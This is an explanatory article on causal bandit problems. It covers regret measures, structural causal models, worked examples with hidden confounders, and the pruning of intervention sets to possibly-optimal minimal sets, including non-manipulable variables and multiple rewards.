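# Choosing which variables to intervene on in a known causal graph: regret in causal bandit problems

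## The problem: repeated interventions, unknown effects and regret

A causal bandit is a repeated decision problem in which each action sets one or more variables of a causal system and then produces a reward. The decision-maker, or learner, starts with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables may directly affect which others. The graph does not show how strong the effects are or what form they take. The learner tries to lose as little reward as possible while finding out which action is best.

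*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) illustrates the problem with a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. She does not know how the three combine to affect yield. Each season she can control at most one of them: temperature with heat lamps or shade, the nutrient with a choice of fertilizer, or moisture with irrigation or rain covers. The weather determines the rest. At harvest she observes all three values and the yield, and she has a limited number of seasons to find the best single intervention. Drug testing and policy trials often have the same structure.

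Ignoring the graph and treating every possible intervention as an unrelated option can still work, but it wastes trials. The graph can show before the first trial that some interventions are never better than others. It also links the remaining interventions, so a farmer who spends a season intervening on irrigation can also learn something about temperature.

### Bandits and regret

A multi-armed bandit is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each of T rounds, the learner plays one of a fixed set of arms (the available actions) and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution. The learner does not know these distributions, which stay the same from round to round. It can play the arm with the best record so far to earn reward now, or a less familiar arm to gain information that may earn more later.

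In an ordinary bandit, playing one arm gives no information about the others. Some bandit problems have structure that links the arms. For example, if a learner knows that two coins' chances of heads add up to one, it can learn about both by tossing either. Causal bandits have such structure because all their arms act on the same system.

Write $\mu_a$ for the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest mean among the arms, and $A_t$ for the arm played in round $t$. The cumulative regret after T rounds is

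$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{A_t}\right],$$

the expected reward lost compared with playing the best arm every time. The gap of an arm, $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$, is the expected cost of playing it once. Let $N_a(T)$ be the number of times the learner plays arm $a$. These counts add up to T, so grouping the rounds by arm turns the definition into

$$R_T = \sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

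An arm with a gap of 0.4 that the learner plays 50 times therefore adds 20 to the regret. Most bandit proofs start from this decomposition. The learner cannot change the gaps, so it can lower its regret only by playing inferior arms less often. The surest way to do that is to remove inferior arms before play begins.

The definition compares the learner with the arm that has the highest mean, not with the arm whose drawn rewards had the highest total. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls this quantity the pseudo-regret and prefers it partly because, under the second comparison, random fluctuations alone generally rule out any bound on expected regret better than the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

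Algorithms are usually judged by how fast their regret grows with T. A learner that never settles on the best arm loses a roughly constant amount per round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Good algorithms keep regret on a given problem to the order of $\log T$. One example is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The logarithmic bound depends on the gaps and becomes weak when they are tiny.

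Many papers therefore prove worst-case bounds, which hold for every problem in some class and typically grow like $\sqrt{T}$. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) aims to minimize this worst-case regret. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) instead bounds Bayesian regret, which averages over a prior distribution on possible environments. This average can be low even when regret is high in an environment that has low probability under the prior, so a Bayesian bound does not imply a worst-case bound of the same size.

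Cumulative regret counts the learner's loss in every round, but sometimes only the final choice matters. Simple regret is the gap of the one arm that the learner recommends after the last round. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, each wrong treatment harms a patient, so cumulative regret is the right measure. When a cosmetics company tests several formulas of a cream before selling any of them, only the quality of the product it finally sells matters to it, so simple regret is the right measure.

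A low cumulative regret does give some guarantee about the final choice. Suppose the learner recommends an arm at random, with probability equal to the share of rounds in which it played that arm. Its expected simple regret is then exactly $R_T/T$. Yet an algorithm that is excellent by the cumulative measure cannot be excellent by the simple one. Bubeck and colleagues consider any set of three or more arms with 0-or-1 rewards and distinct means below 1. If an algorithm guarantees cumulative regret of order $\varepsilon(T)$ on all problems, then for some ordering of those arms its expected simple regret is at least

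$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(T)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero gap and D is a constant. With $\varepsilon(T) = \ln T$, the best achievable rate, the bound becomes $\frac{\Delta}{2}T^{-D}$, which falls only as a power of T. Playing all arms equally often makes simple regret fall exponentially.

This happens because a low-regret algorithm plays each weak-looking arm only about $\log T$ times. If the best arm starts with a run of bad luck, the learner may never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. The result concerns long experiments. The same paper reports that, for small and moderate numbers of rounds, algorithms built for cumulative regret can give better final recommendations than playing every arm equally often. Lattimore and colleagues chose simple regret for their farmer because she has a fixed budget of seasons and will keep to one policy afterwards.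 Most later work on choosing variables in a known graph uses cumulative regret.

### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations that produce each variable from its direct causes and random noise. It has four parts: the observed variables, the background variables that the learner does not see, one equation for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The equation for variable $V_i$ has the form

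$$v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of its observed direct causes, its parents, and $u_i$ for the background variables that enter the equation. In each round the environment draws fresh background values, and the equations then fix the observed variables one after another, causes before effects.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use a clinic to show why the equations matter. Let U be a patient's age, scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest patients, those with U of at least 0.8, and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below $0.4 - \eta$ under treatment 1, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 0.4. With $\eta = 0.1$, treatment 1 looks better in the clinic's records, where 37.5% of the patients on it recover and nobody on treatment 0 does, since all of those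 patients are old. But if the clinic gave everybody the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1.

If the learner cannot see age, then age is a hidden confounder, which is an unobserved common cause of two observed variables, here the treatment and the recovery. The two comparisons differ because one only observes the treatment and the other sets it. In causal inference, $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its distribution when someone sets X to x. We compute the latter by replacing the equation for X with the constant x, leaving all other equations and the distribution of the background variables unchanged, and working out Y again. A bandit algorithm that assigns the treatments itself estimates these distributions under intervention from its own plays, so hidden age would not mislead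 it. Hidden confounders still affect which arms are worth playing, as the running example below shows.

The causal graph summarizes the model qualitatively, with a node for each observed variable and an arrow from V to W if V appears in the equation for W. These arrows never form a loop. An arrow from V to W allows a direct effect of any strength, including zero. Leaving it out is the stronger assumption, because that rules out any direct effect. A dashed double-headed arrow joins two variables that share a background cause. Setting a variable with the do-operator removes all arrows into it, since the variable no longer depends on its usual causes.

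In the standard causal bandit, the learner knows the graph and which variable is the reward, but not the equations or the distribution of the background variables. Very different equations can fit the same graph, so any claim the learner derives from the graph alone must hold for every model that fits that graph.

### Interventions as arms

A hard intervention, written do(X=x), fixes a variable at a constant. The farmer's rain covers are a hard intervention if they keep the soil dry whatever the weather. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes, but the variable still depends on them. For example, better drainage makes the soil dry out faster, but its moisture still depends on rain. A conditional intervention sets a variable by a rule based on other variables the learner has already observed, such as "irrigate if the forecast is dry".

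Terminology differs between papers. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls hard interventions "atomic" and conditional interventions, which follow a rule, "soft" or "policy" interventions.

Researchers first brought causal models into the study of bandits to address confounding. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, described a casino whose slot machines exploit gamblers' habits, where standard bandit algorithms do no better than guessing. Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid (2016) named the causal bandit problem, defined its general form, and proved that knowing the graph can reduce simple regret when many independent causes act directly on the reward. Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, let the learner fix any set of variables in a graph with hidden confounders, and asked which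 sets are worth fixing.

In the 2016 formulation, the learner is given the graph, the name of the reward variable and a list of allowed interventions. Each round, it picks one intervention from the list, then sees the reward and the values of all variables it did not set. An ordinary bandit with K arms is the special case in which a single variable X has K possible values and an arrow to the reward. A learner can also run any ordinary bandit algorithm on a causal bandit by treating each intervention as a separate arm and ignoring everything except the reward, so this is the baseline a causal method has to beat.

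It is a poor option when there are many variables. Suppose the learner may set any of n binary variables, in any combination, by hard interventions. For each variable it has three choices: leave it alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. The choices multiply, so there are $3^n$ arms, including the arm that sets nothing, written do(). Counting by the number of variables set gives the same total,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}2^k = 3^n,$$

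because there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k variables and $2^k$ ways to assign their values. Lee and Bareinboim's three test problems have two, four and five such variables, and hence 9, 81 and 243 arms. Ten variables give 59,049 arms and twenty give about 3.5 billion. An algorithm that must try each arm even once before it can compare them has no hope with twenty variables, however well it behaves afterwards.

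### The running example

A small model shows most of the difficulties. Its graph is Z → X → Y, with a hidden confounder U of X and Y. All variables are binary and Y is the reward. U and Z are independent fair coins, and N is independent noise that equals 1 with probability 0.1. The equations are

$$X = Z \oplus U \oplus N, \qquad Y = X \oplus (1-U),$$

where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", or xor, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The model adapts one that Lee and Bareinboim built to show that control of Z can be worth more than control of X, even though X is the only parent of the reward.

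The equation for Y has a plain reading: the reward is 1 exactly when X equals U. The learner cannot see U, but X normally carries a trace of it. Substituting the equation for X into the equation for Y makes U cancel, since $U \oplus U = 0$:

$$Y = Z \oplus N \oplus 1.$$

If we don't intervene on X, the reward is 1 exactly when Z = N. The mean reward is therefore P(N=0) = 0.9 under do(Z=0) and P(N=1) = 0.1 under do(Z=1). Under do(), Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is $\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.1) = 0.5$.

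Setting X breaks the cancellation. With X held at 0 or 1, the reward depends on whether U, a fair coin, happens to match that constant, so the mean is 0.5. Setting Z as well changes nothing, because Z reaches Y only through X. The two variables give $3^2 = 9$ arms:

| Arms | Number of arms | Mean reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(Z=0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| do(Z=1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| do() | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
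| do(X=0), do(X=1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| do(X=x, Z=z), for each pair of values | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A learner who sets only Z does better here than one who sets both variables, because holding X constant removes the information about U that made the high reward possible. Contrary to common intuition, then, it is not always best to control more variables, or to control the variable that acts most directly on the outcome.

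Passive records would not reveal the problem. The reward is 1 in 90% of the undisturbed rounds where X = 1 and Z = 0. A learner who therefore plays do(X=1, Z=0) gets a reward of 1 in only 50% of rounds.

Suppose the learner plays each of the nine arms 100 times. By the decomposition of regret, do(Z=0) contributes nothing, do(Z=1) contributes 80 and each of the other seven arms contributes 40, for a total of 360 over 900 rounds. If the learner then recommends the arm with the highest average reward, it will pick a wrong one in fewer than one run in a million. Its simple regret is therefore close to zero, even though its cumulative regret is large.

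A learner that always sets both variables loses 0.4 in every round, or 400 over 1,000 rounds, and more data does not reduce this loss. Lee and Bareinboim simulated this behavior in a noisier version of the model, where the best arm has a mean of 0.773 and the arms that set both variables have means of about 0.5. A standard algorithm restricted to those arms accumulated a regret of 272.1 in 1,000 rounds, which matches the gap of about 0.27 per round between these means.

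### What to settle before choosing a method

Causal bandit methods make different assumptions, and a regret bound means little unless we know them. The most basic assumption is about which variables the learner can set, and how many at once. The farmer can set at most one variable per season, which leaves $2n + 1$ arms for n binary variables instead of $3^n$. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* studies interventions on a fixed number of variables. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* allows for variables that nobody can set, such as a patient's age. In the running example, if the learner cannot set Z, the remaining arms are do(), do(X=0) and do(X=1), which all have a mean of 0.5, so every choice is equally good.

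What the learner observes, and when, matters as much. If it observes only the reward, it can still use the graph to drop arms in advance. If it also observes the other variables after each round, one play can provide information about several arms. In the running example, nothing confounds Z with the reward, so rounds of do() in which Z is 0 are as good as plays of do(Z=0) for estimating that arm's mean. The same rounds can't be used directly to estimate the mean for do(X=1), because U affects both X and Y.

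The learner can also adapt its choice to observations that arrive before it acts. These observations are called the context, and a problem that includes them is a contextual bandit. Context can change which variable is worth controlling. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) gives an example in which controlling one variable is better than controlling another only if the learner can first observe a third.

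Some methods require knowledge beyond the graph. They may assume no hidden confounders, effects of a particular form, or useful data from an earlier period. For general graphs, Lattimore and colleagues assume that the learner already knows how each intervention changes the distribution of the reward's parents, the variables with a direct arrow into the reward. The learner then only has to learn how the reward depends on its parents. With n parents of k values each, there are $k^n$ combinations of parent values, and *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* cites a Bayesian regret bound of order $\sqrt{k^nT}$ under this assumption.

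Lattimore and colleagues concede that the assumption is "somewhat limiting", though they suggest that earlier experiments on the same variables could supply the distributions. It also requires that there be no hidden confounding between the reward and its parents. In the running example, X is the reward's only parent and is a fair coin under do(), do(Z=0) and do(Z=1), but the mean rewards are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. A method that predicted the reward from the distribution of X alone would rate these arms as equal.

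Regret also depends on the benchmark, the best policy against which it is measured. In the running example, a learner that may only set both variables has no regret relative to its own four arms, since each has a mean reward of 0.5, but it loses 0.4 per round relative to the best of all nine arms. Allowing soft interventions raises the benchmark further. A soft intervention that let Z flip X only when N = 1 would make X follow U more closely and bring the mean reward to 0.95 with no other change, so a learner who always plays do(Z=0) would have a regret of 0.05 per round. Conditional interventions on X add nothing if the learner can observe only Z, because Z carries no information about U. If the learner could observe U, setting X equal to U would earn the reward every time. Regret bounds in two papers can therefore have the same form for the same graph but guarantee quite different amounts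 of reward.

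## Discarding sets of variables that can never be best to fix

A learner that can fix any subset of n binary variables by hard interventions has $3^n$ arms, but the causal graph can rule out most of them before the learner collects any data. Lee and Bareinboim do this with two reductions. One removes arms that fix a variable when doing so doesn't affect the reward. The other removes a set of variables when some other set always has an arm that is at least as good.

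For each set of variables, both reductions either keep all the arms that fix it or discard them all, because the graph does not show which values are better. In the running example, the graph shows that Z may affect X but not whether Z=0 or Z=1 is the helpful value, since swapping the two labels gives another model with the same graph.

### Removing redundant variables

In the running example, setting Z does not affect the reward once X is fixed, so the four arms do(X=x, Z=z) duplicate do(X=0) and do(X=1). Dropping them leaves five of the nine arms.

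The general version of this argument uses the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's three rules for rewriting statements about interventions from the graph alone. Rule 3 gives a condition for dropping an intervention. For two sets of variables $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{W}$, it allows

$$P(y \mid do(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{w})) = P(y \mid do(\mathbf{x}))$$

if $\mathbf{X}$ blocks every route from $\mathbf{W}$ to Y after we delete all arrows into both sets. With those arrows gone, a variable in $\mathbf{W}$ can reach Y only along a chain of arrows that starts at that variable. So the rule applies when every such chain passes through a variable that do($\mathbf{x}$) already fixes.

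A set of variables is a minimal intervention set if no smaller set contained in it gives the same mean reward, for all values, in every model that fits the graph. Lee and Bareinboim proved that a set is minimal exactly when each member has a directed path to the reward that avoids the other members. If a member has no such path, it can be dropped without changing the mean reward, by rule 3 of the do-calculus. If every member has one, the set can be shown to be minimal using a model in which each variable is the sum of its parents and a random bit. In that model, setting a member higher than its usual average raises the reward, so leaving that member out changes the mean.

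The test does not depend on hidden confounders. The empty set always passes, as does any single ancestor of the reward (a variable with a directed path to it).

One of Lee and Bareinboim's test problems has four binary variables besides the reward. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ each affect both $X_1$ and $X_2$, which affect the reward. Of the 81 arms, 36 fix both $X_1$ and $X_2$. Once those are fixed, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ no longer affect the reward, so 32 of these arms duplicate the four that fix only $X_1$ and $X_2$. Removing the duplicates leaves 49 arms.

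### Removing sets that another set always matches

In the running example, the arm that sets nothing, do(), can go too. Since nothing confounds Z with the reward, the mean reward of do() is an average of the means of the two arms that fix Z:

$$\mu_{do()} = P(Z=0)\,\mu_{do(Z=0)} + P(Z=1)\,\mu_{do(Z=1)}.$$

An average cannot exceed the larger of the numbers it averages, so one of those two arms is always at least as good as do(), whatever the equations. Discarding do() leaves four arms.

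Lee and Bareinboim call the sets that survive both reductions possibly-optimal minimal intervention sets, or POMISs. Write $\mu_{\mathbf{x}^*}$ for the mean reward of the best arm that fixes $\mathbf{X}$. A minimal intervention set $\mathbf{X}$ is a POMIS if there is at least one model that fits the graph in which

$$\mu_{\mathbf{x}^*} > \mu_{\mathbf{w}^*} \quad \text{for every other minimal intervention set } \mathbf{W}.$$

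The learner cannot safely drop a POMIS, because that set might be strictly best in the true model, which the learner doesn't know. It can drop every other set, because a discarded arm may tie with the best retained arm but cannot beat it.

*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines possible optimality and minimality as separate properties. In the running example, {X, Z} is possibly optimal in that paper's sense because it does exactly as well as {X}, which can be best, but it is not a POMIS because Z is redundant. *Chronological Causal Bandits* (2021) uses the name POMIS slightly differently, applying it to the four surviving arms rather than to the sets of variables they fix.

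### Without hidden confounding, fix all the reward parents

If the reward shares no hidden cause with any of its ancestors, the full set of the reward's parents is the only POMIS, however large the graph. The proof generalizes the averaging argument for do().

Take any arm do($\mathbf{w}$), and let $\mathbf{P}$ be the reward parents that it does not set. We can split its mean reward according to the values $\mathbf{p}$ that those parents happen to take:

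$$\mu_{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{\mathbf{p}} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\mathbf{w}), \mathbf{p}]\;P(\mathbf{p} \mid do(\mathbf{w})).$$

Observing a parent at some value could differ from setting it there only if the observation carried information about a hidden cause of the reward. By assumption there is no such shared cause, so rule 2 of the do-calculus lets us replace the observation by an intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\mathbf{w}), \mathbf{p}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{p})].$$

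Now every reward parent has a fixed value. Any other variable that the arm sets can no longer affect the reward, so rule 3 lets us drop the intervention on it. Each term in the sum is therefore the mean reward of an arm that fixes exactly the reward parents. No term can exceed the mean reward of the best such arm, so the weighted average of the terms cannot either.

For example, suppose the graph is Z → X → Y with no hidden confounders, and the mean reward is 0.3 under do(X=0) and 0.7 under do(X=1). If do(Z=0) makes X equal to 1 in 80% of rounds, its mean reward is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. The learner would get a mean reward of 0.7 by setting X to 1 directly.

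The set of all the reward's parents cannot be discarded, because in some models every arm that leaves one of them free is worse. In one such model, every variable except the reward is the xor of its parents and a fair coin, and the reward is nearly always 1 when all its parents are 0 and nearly always 0 otherwise. Fixing all the reward's parents at 0 gives an expected reward of almost 1 per round. If an arm leaves one of them free, that parent is 0 only half the time, so the expected reward is about half that at best.

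In the four-variable problem, this result reduces the 49 remaining arms to the four that fix $X_1$ and $X_2$. With twenty binary variables and two reward parents, it would reduce about 3.5 billion arms to four.

### Why hidden confounders change the answer

With a hidden confounder of the reward and one of its ancestors, the step that replaces an observation by an intervention can fail. This happens in the running example:

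$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(Z=0), X=1] = 0.9, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(Z=0, X=1)] = 0.5.$$

Fixing X destroys the correlation between X and U that was producing the reward.

It can even be best to set nothing. Lee and Bareinboim give a model on the same chain in which the hidden cause U, a fair coin, affects Z and Y instead of X and Y. The equations are

$$Z = 1 - U, \qquad X = Z, \qquad Y = X \oplus U.$$

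Without intervention, X is always the opposite of U, and the reward is 1 in every round. If X is fixed at either value, the reward is 1 only half the time. A hospital could face a similar problem if its nurses adjust doses in response to signs that nobody records, because a rule that gave every patient the same dose would prevent those adjustments.

However, fixing the reward's parents can still be the best choice in some models with a hidden confounder. Suppose X follows the same equation as in the running example, but the reward is 1 whenever X or U is 1. Then do(X=1) gives a reward of 1 every time, while do(Z=1), the better of the two arms that fix Z, does so 95% of the time. The graph is the same as before, so it isn't enough to determine whether fixing X or Z is better, and the learner has to try both.

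For the chain Z → X → Y, the sets worth fixing depend on where the hidden confounders are:

| Hidden confounders | POMISs | Arms, if X and Z are binary |
|---|---|---|
| None | {X} | 2 |
| Of Z and Y | ∅, {X} | 3 |
| Of X and Y (the running example) | {X}, {Z} | 4 |
| Of Z and Y, and of X and Y | ∅, {X}, {Z} | 5 |

The reward parent X appears in every row because the full set of reward parents is a POMIS in any graph. Controlling the direct causes of the reward is therefore reasonable, but hidden confounders can add other sets worth trying. This makes it a strong assumption to leave a dashed arrow out of the graph, since doing so rules out a hidden confounder between two variables. A learner whose graph wrongly omitted the confounder of X and Y would keep only {X} and discard do(Z=0), the best arm in the running example.

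### The territory and its border

To find the POMISs of a larger graph, Lee and Bareinboim work out how far the influence of hidden confounders extends from the reward. They call the result the minimal unobserved-confounders' territory, or territory for short. They first discard every variable that is not an ancestor of the reward. Starting with the set {Y}, they add every variable that a chain of dashed arrows connects to the set, then every descendant of the variables now in the set. They repeat these two additions until the set stops changing.

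The interventional border consists of the variables outside the territory that are parents of variables inside it. No hidden cause affects variables both inside and outside the territory, so the reward has the same distribution whether the border variables are observed at given values or set to them.

The border therefore corresponds to the reward's parents in the unconfounded case, with the whole territory treated as one enlarged reward. If we don't intervene inside the territory, the same averaging proof shows that fixing the border is at least as good as fixing anything further upstream.

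The learner may also want to intervene inside the territory. Doing so cuts arrows, including dashed ones, and the territory of the cut graph can be smaller. Write $G_{\overline{\mathbf{X}}}$ for the graph G after we delete every arrow into $\mathbf{X}$, and $\mathrm{IB}(G, Y)$ for the border. The main theorem is that

$$\mathbf{X} \text{ is a POMIS} \iff \mathrm{IB}(G_{\overline{\mathbf{X}}}, Y) = \mathbf{X}.$$

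A set of variables is worth trying if it is the border of the graph that remains after removing the arrows into the set. Otherwise, the best arm that fixes the border is always at least as good as the best arm that fixes the original set.

The averaging argument proves that every set failing the test can be discarded. To prove that every set passing it must be kept, Lee and Bareinboim construct a model for each one. In this model, each hidden confounder inside the territory sends matching signals along two routes, and the reward is 1 only if the signals still agree when they arrive. Fixing the border at 0 leaves the signals intact and gives a mean reward of nearly 1. Fixing any variable inside the territory disrupts at least one signal and lowers the mean reward to a half or less.

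In the running example, the territory starts as {Y}. The dashed arrow between X and Y adds X, whose only descendant is Y, so the territory is {X, Y} and its border is {Z}. The four possible sets give these results:

| Set to test | Territory after the cut | Border | POMIS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {X, Y} | {Z} | No |
| {Z} | {X, Y} | {Z} | Yes |
| {X} | {Y} | {X} | Yes |
| {X, Z} | {Y} | {X} | No |

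Cutting the arrows into X removes both the dashed arrow and the arrow from Z. The reward then has no hidden confounder, so its territory contains only the reward itself. The learner keeps do(Z=0), do(Z=1), do(X=0) and do(X=1). These include the worst arm, do(Z=1), because the graph does not show which value of Z is better. Playing each remaining arm 100 times gives a regret of 160, compared with 360 for all nine arms.

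Park and Lee point out that "possible" here covers every model that fits the graph, and that the number of values each variable can take is part of the model. Lee and Bareinboim's proof uses variables with many values when there are several hidden confounders. If a learner's variables are all binary, discarding sets that are not on the list is still safe, but the proof no longer guarantees that every set on the list is needed.

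### Listing every set worth fixing

One way to find all the POMISs is to cut the arrows into each possible set in turn and record the border. Every border found in this way is a POMIS, even when it differs from the set whose arrows we cut, and every POMIS turns up eventually. But n variables have $2^n$ subsets. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm avoids most of them by using two facts. Once we know a territory, cutting arrows into variables outside it does not change the territory or its border. And everything that remains to be found lies in the smaller graph made up of the territory and its border. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

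1. Find the territory and border of the original graph, and record the border.
2. Keep only the territory and the border, and cut all arrows into the border.
3. List the territory's variables, leaving out the reward, with effects before their causes.
4. Take each variable on the list in turn, cut the arrows into it, and find the new territory and border. If the border includes a variable that an earlier step has already dealt with, skip it. Otherwise record the border, and repeat the search inside the new territory using only variables later in the list.

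Lee and Bareinboim illustrate the algorithm on a graph with six variables, S, T, W, X, Z and the reward Y. (Here T is a variable, not the number of rounds.) The solid arrows are S → W, T → X, T → Y, Z → X, W → Y and X → Y. One hidden confounder links W and X, and another links Z and Y.

The territory grows from {Y} in three steps. The dashed arrow from Y adds Z. X is a descendant of Z, so it comes in next, and the dashed arrow from X then adds W. The parents outside this territory are S and T. The list of variables to cut is X, Z, W, and the search runs like this:

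| Arrows cut into | Territory | Border | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {W, X, Y, Z} | {S, T} | Recorded |
| X | {Y} | {T, W, X} | Recorded |
| Z | {Y} | {T, W, X} | Skipped, since X came earlier |
| W | {X, Y, Z} | {T, W} | Recorded |

Cutting the arrows into X isolates Z from the reward, so the dashed arrow between Z and Y no longer matters. After the cut at W, the territory still contains X and Z, but both came earlier in the list, so the search stops. The POMISs are {S, T}, {T, W} and {T, W, X}. The algorithm examined four graphs, whereas checking every subset would have required 32. A different order can add a step, and Lee and Bareinboim leave open how the order affects the amount of work in general.

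If all the variables are binary, these sets have 4, 4 and 8 arms, or 16 in total, compared with 243 before any pruning. Just removing redundant variables would leave 75 arms. S is useless once W is fixed, so there are five useful ways to treat that pair: leave both alone, set S to either value, or set W to either value. The same goes for Z and X. T has a direct arrow to the reward, so it keeps its three options, which gives $5 \times 5 \times 3 = 75$ arms.

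In the model that Lee and Bareinboim simulated on this graph, both hidden confounders cancel out of the reward if the learner leaves W, X and Z alone. What remains is

$$Y = 1 \oplus S \oplus \text{noise},$$

and setting S to 0 gives a mean reward of about 0.80. No arm that fixes all five variables does better than about 0.54. T also cancels out of this particular reward, so the two arms that set S to 0 and T to either value are tied. The graph still pairs S with T, because in other models the value of T matters.

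### Variables that nobody can set

So far the learner has been able to set every variable except the reward. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-Manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2019) drops that assumption. In its example, diet affects cholesterol, cholesterol affects heart failure, and a hidden confounder links diet and heart failure. If a doctor could set cholesterol directly, the POMISs would be the empty set and {cholesterol}. Setting diet would be pointless because diet affects heart failure only through cholesterol.

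But nobody can set cholesterol directly. Diet was discarded only because cholesterol was a better target, so diet is now worth trying again. Simply crossing out the POMISs that contain cholesterol would be a mistake, because only the empty set would remain and the doctor would never try changing anyone's diet.

The correct method is to remove the non-manipulable variables from the graph first and look for POMISs afterwards. Removing a variable must preserve the influence that passes through it, which takes two rules:

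- Draw an arrow from V to W if the original graph has one, or if it has a directed path from V to W on which every variable in between is non-manipulable.
- Draw a dashed arrow between V and W if the original graph has one, or if some hidden cause reaches both of them along directed paths on which every variable in between is non-manipulable.

This operation is called latent projection. In the diet example, it produces a direct arrow from diet to heart failure beside the dashed one. The ordinary test then gives the POMISs ∅ and {diet}.

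Lee and Bareinboim prove that the POMISs of the projected graph are exactly those of the original graph when only manipulable variables can be fixed. Given any model of the original graph, we can eliminate a non-manipulable variable by substituting its equation into its children's equations. The resulting model fits the projected graph and keeps the reward distribution of every remaining arm. Conversely, we can turn any model of the projected graph into a model of the original by having the removed variable encode its inputs, which its children then decode.

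A second graph in the paper shows how much the choice of which sets to discard can change. A and B both affect C, and A and C affect the reward. One hidden confounder links A and B, and another links B and the reward.

| Variable that nobody can set | POMISs after crossing out | Correct POMISs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | ∅, {A}, {A, C} |
| A | ∅ | ∅, {B}, {C} |
| B | ∅, {A}, {A, C} | ∅, {A}, {A, C} |
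| C | ∅, {A} | ∅, {A}, {A, B} |

Crossing out the sets that contain a forbidden variable never leaves a wrong set on the list, since a set that can be best among all sets can also be best among fewer, but it can miss sets that belong there. For minimal intervention sets, crossing out gives the complete and correct list, because whether a set has a redundant member does not depend on what else the learner could have set.

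The same thing happens in the running example if nobody can set Z. Projecting out Z leaves X → Y and the dashed arrow between them. The territory is then {X, Y} with an empty border, so do() is back on the list with do(X=0) and do(X=1).

Projection is now a standard first step. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* uses it to build its list of arms, even when the learner observes context before acting. The context can then change which arm on the list is best. Conditional interventions, however, need a different kind of pruning.

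### Several rewards at once

A public health program may have goals for both survival and cost, and a treatment may affect both symptoms and side effects. Each arm then has a mean reward for each goal, and there may be no arm that is best for all of them. The usual aim is to find the Pareto-optimal arms. An arm is Pareto-optimal if no other arm is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one.

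The meaning of "alternative" matters here, as Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, show with a small example. A binary variable X affects two rewards, and shares a hidden cause with the first of them. The mean rewards are:

| Arm | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| do(X=0) | 0 | 1 |
| do(X=1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| do() | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither do(X=0) nor do(X=1) beats do() on both rewards, so comparing arms in pairs keeps all three. But a learner that plays do(X=0) with probability 1/3 and do(X=1) with probability 2/3 in each round has a mean of 1/3 on each reward, which beats do() on both. With only one reward, randomizing could never help, because a weighted average of two means cannot exceed the larger one.

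Randomizing can also help the learner meet a constraint. Suppose the goal is to maximize the average second reward while keeping the average first reward at 0.25 or more. The best single arm is do(), which gives a second reward of 0.25. Choosing between do(X=0) and do(X=1) with a fair coin also gives 0.25 on the first reward, but 0.5 on the second.

Pruning from the graph also becomes harder with several rewards. *Multi-Objective Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which is about finding good interventions when there are several outcomes, extended the territory and border by growing one territory from all the rewards together. Elahi and colleagues proved that this rule can keep sets that are never needed.

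In one of their counterexamples, a hidden cause links a variable $X_1$ to the first reward, $Y_1$, and $X_1$ also affects $Y_1$ through $X_2$. Another descendant of $X_1$, called $X_3$, affects only the second reward, $Y_2$, and has no hidden confounder with it. Fixing $X_3$ at its best value leaves $Y_1$ unchanged and makes $Y_2$ at least as good on average as it is under do(), so the learner never needs do(). The 2025 rule still keeps do() because its territory includes $X_1$ on account of $Y_1$, and then $X_3$ as a descendant of $X_1$, which leaves the border empty.

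The corrected method keeps track of which reward each hidden confounder affects. For each reward, it finds the ancestors that share a hidden cause with that reward. It projects those ancestors out of the graph, as if nobody could set them, and repeats the search until none are left. The parents of the rewards in the final graph form the border. (If one reward can affect another, the method needs further projection steps.) In the running example, it projects out X, which leaves Z as the reward's only parent, so the border is the same as before.

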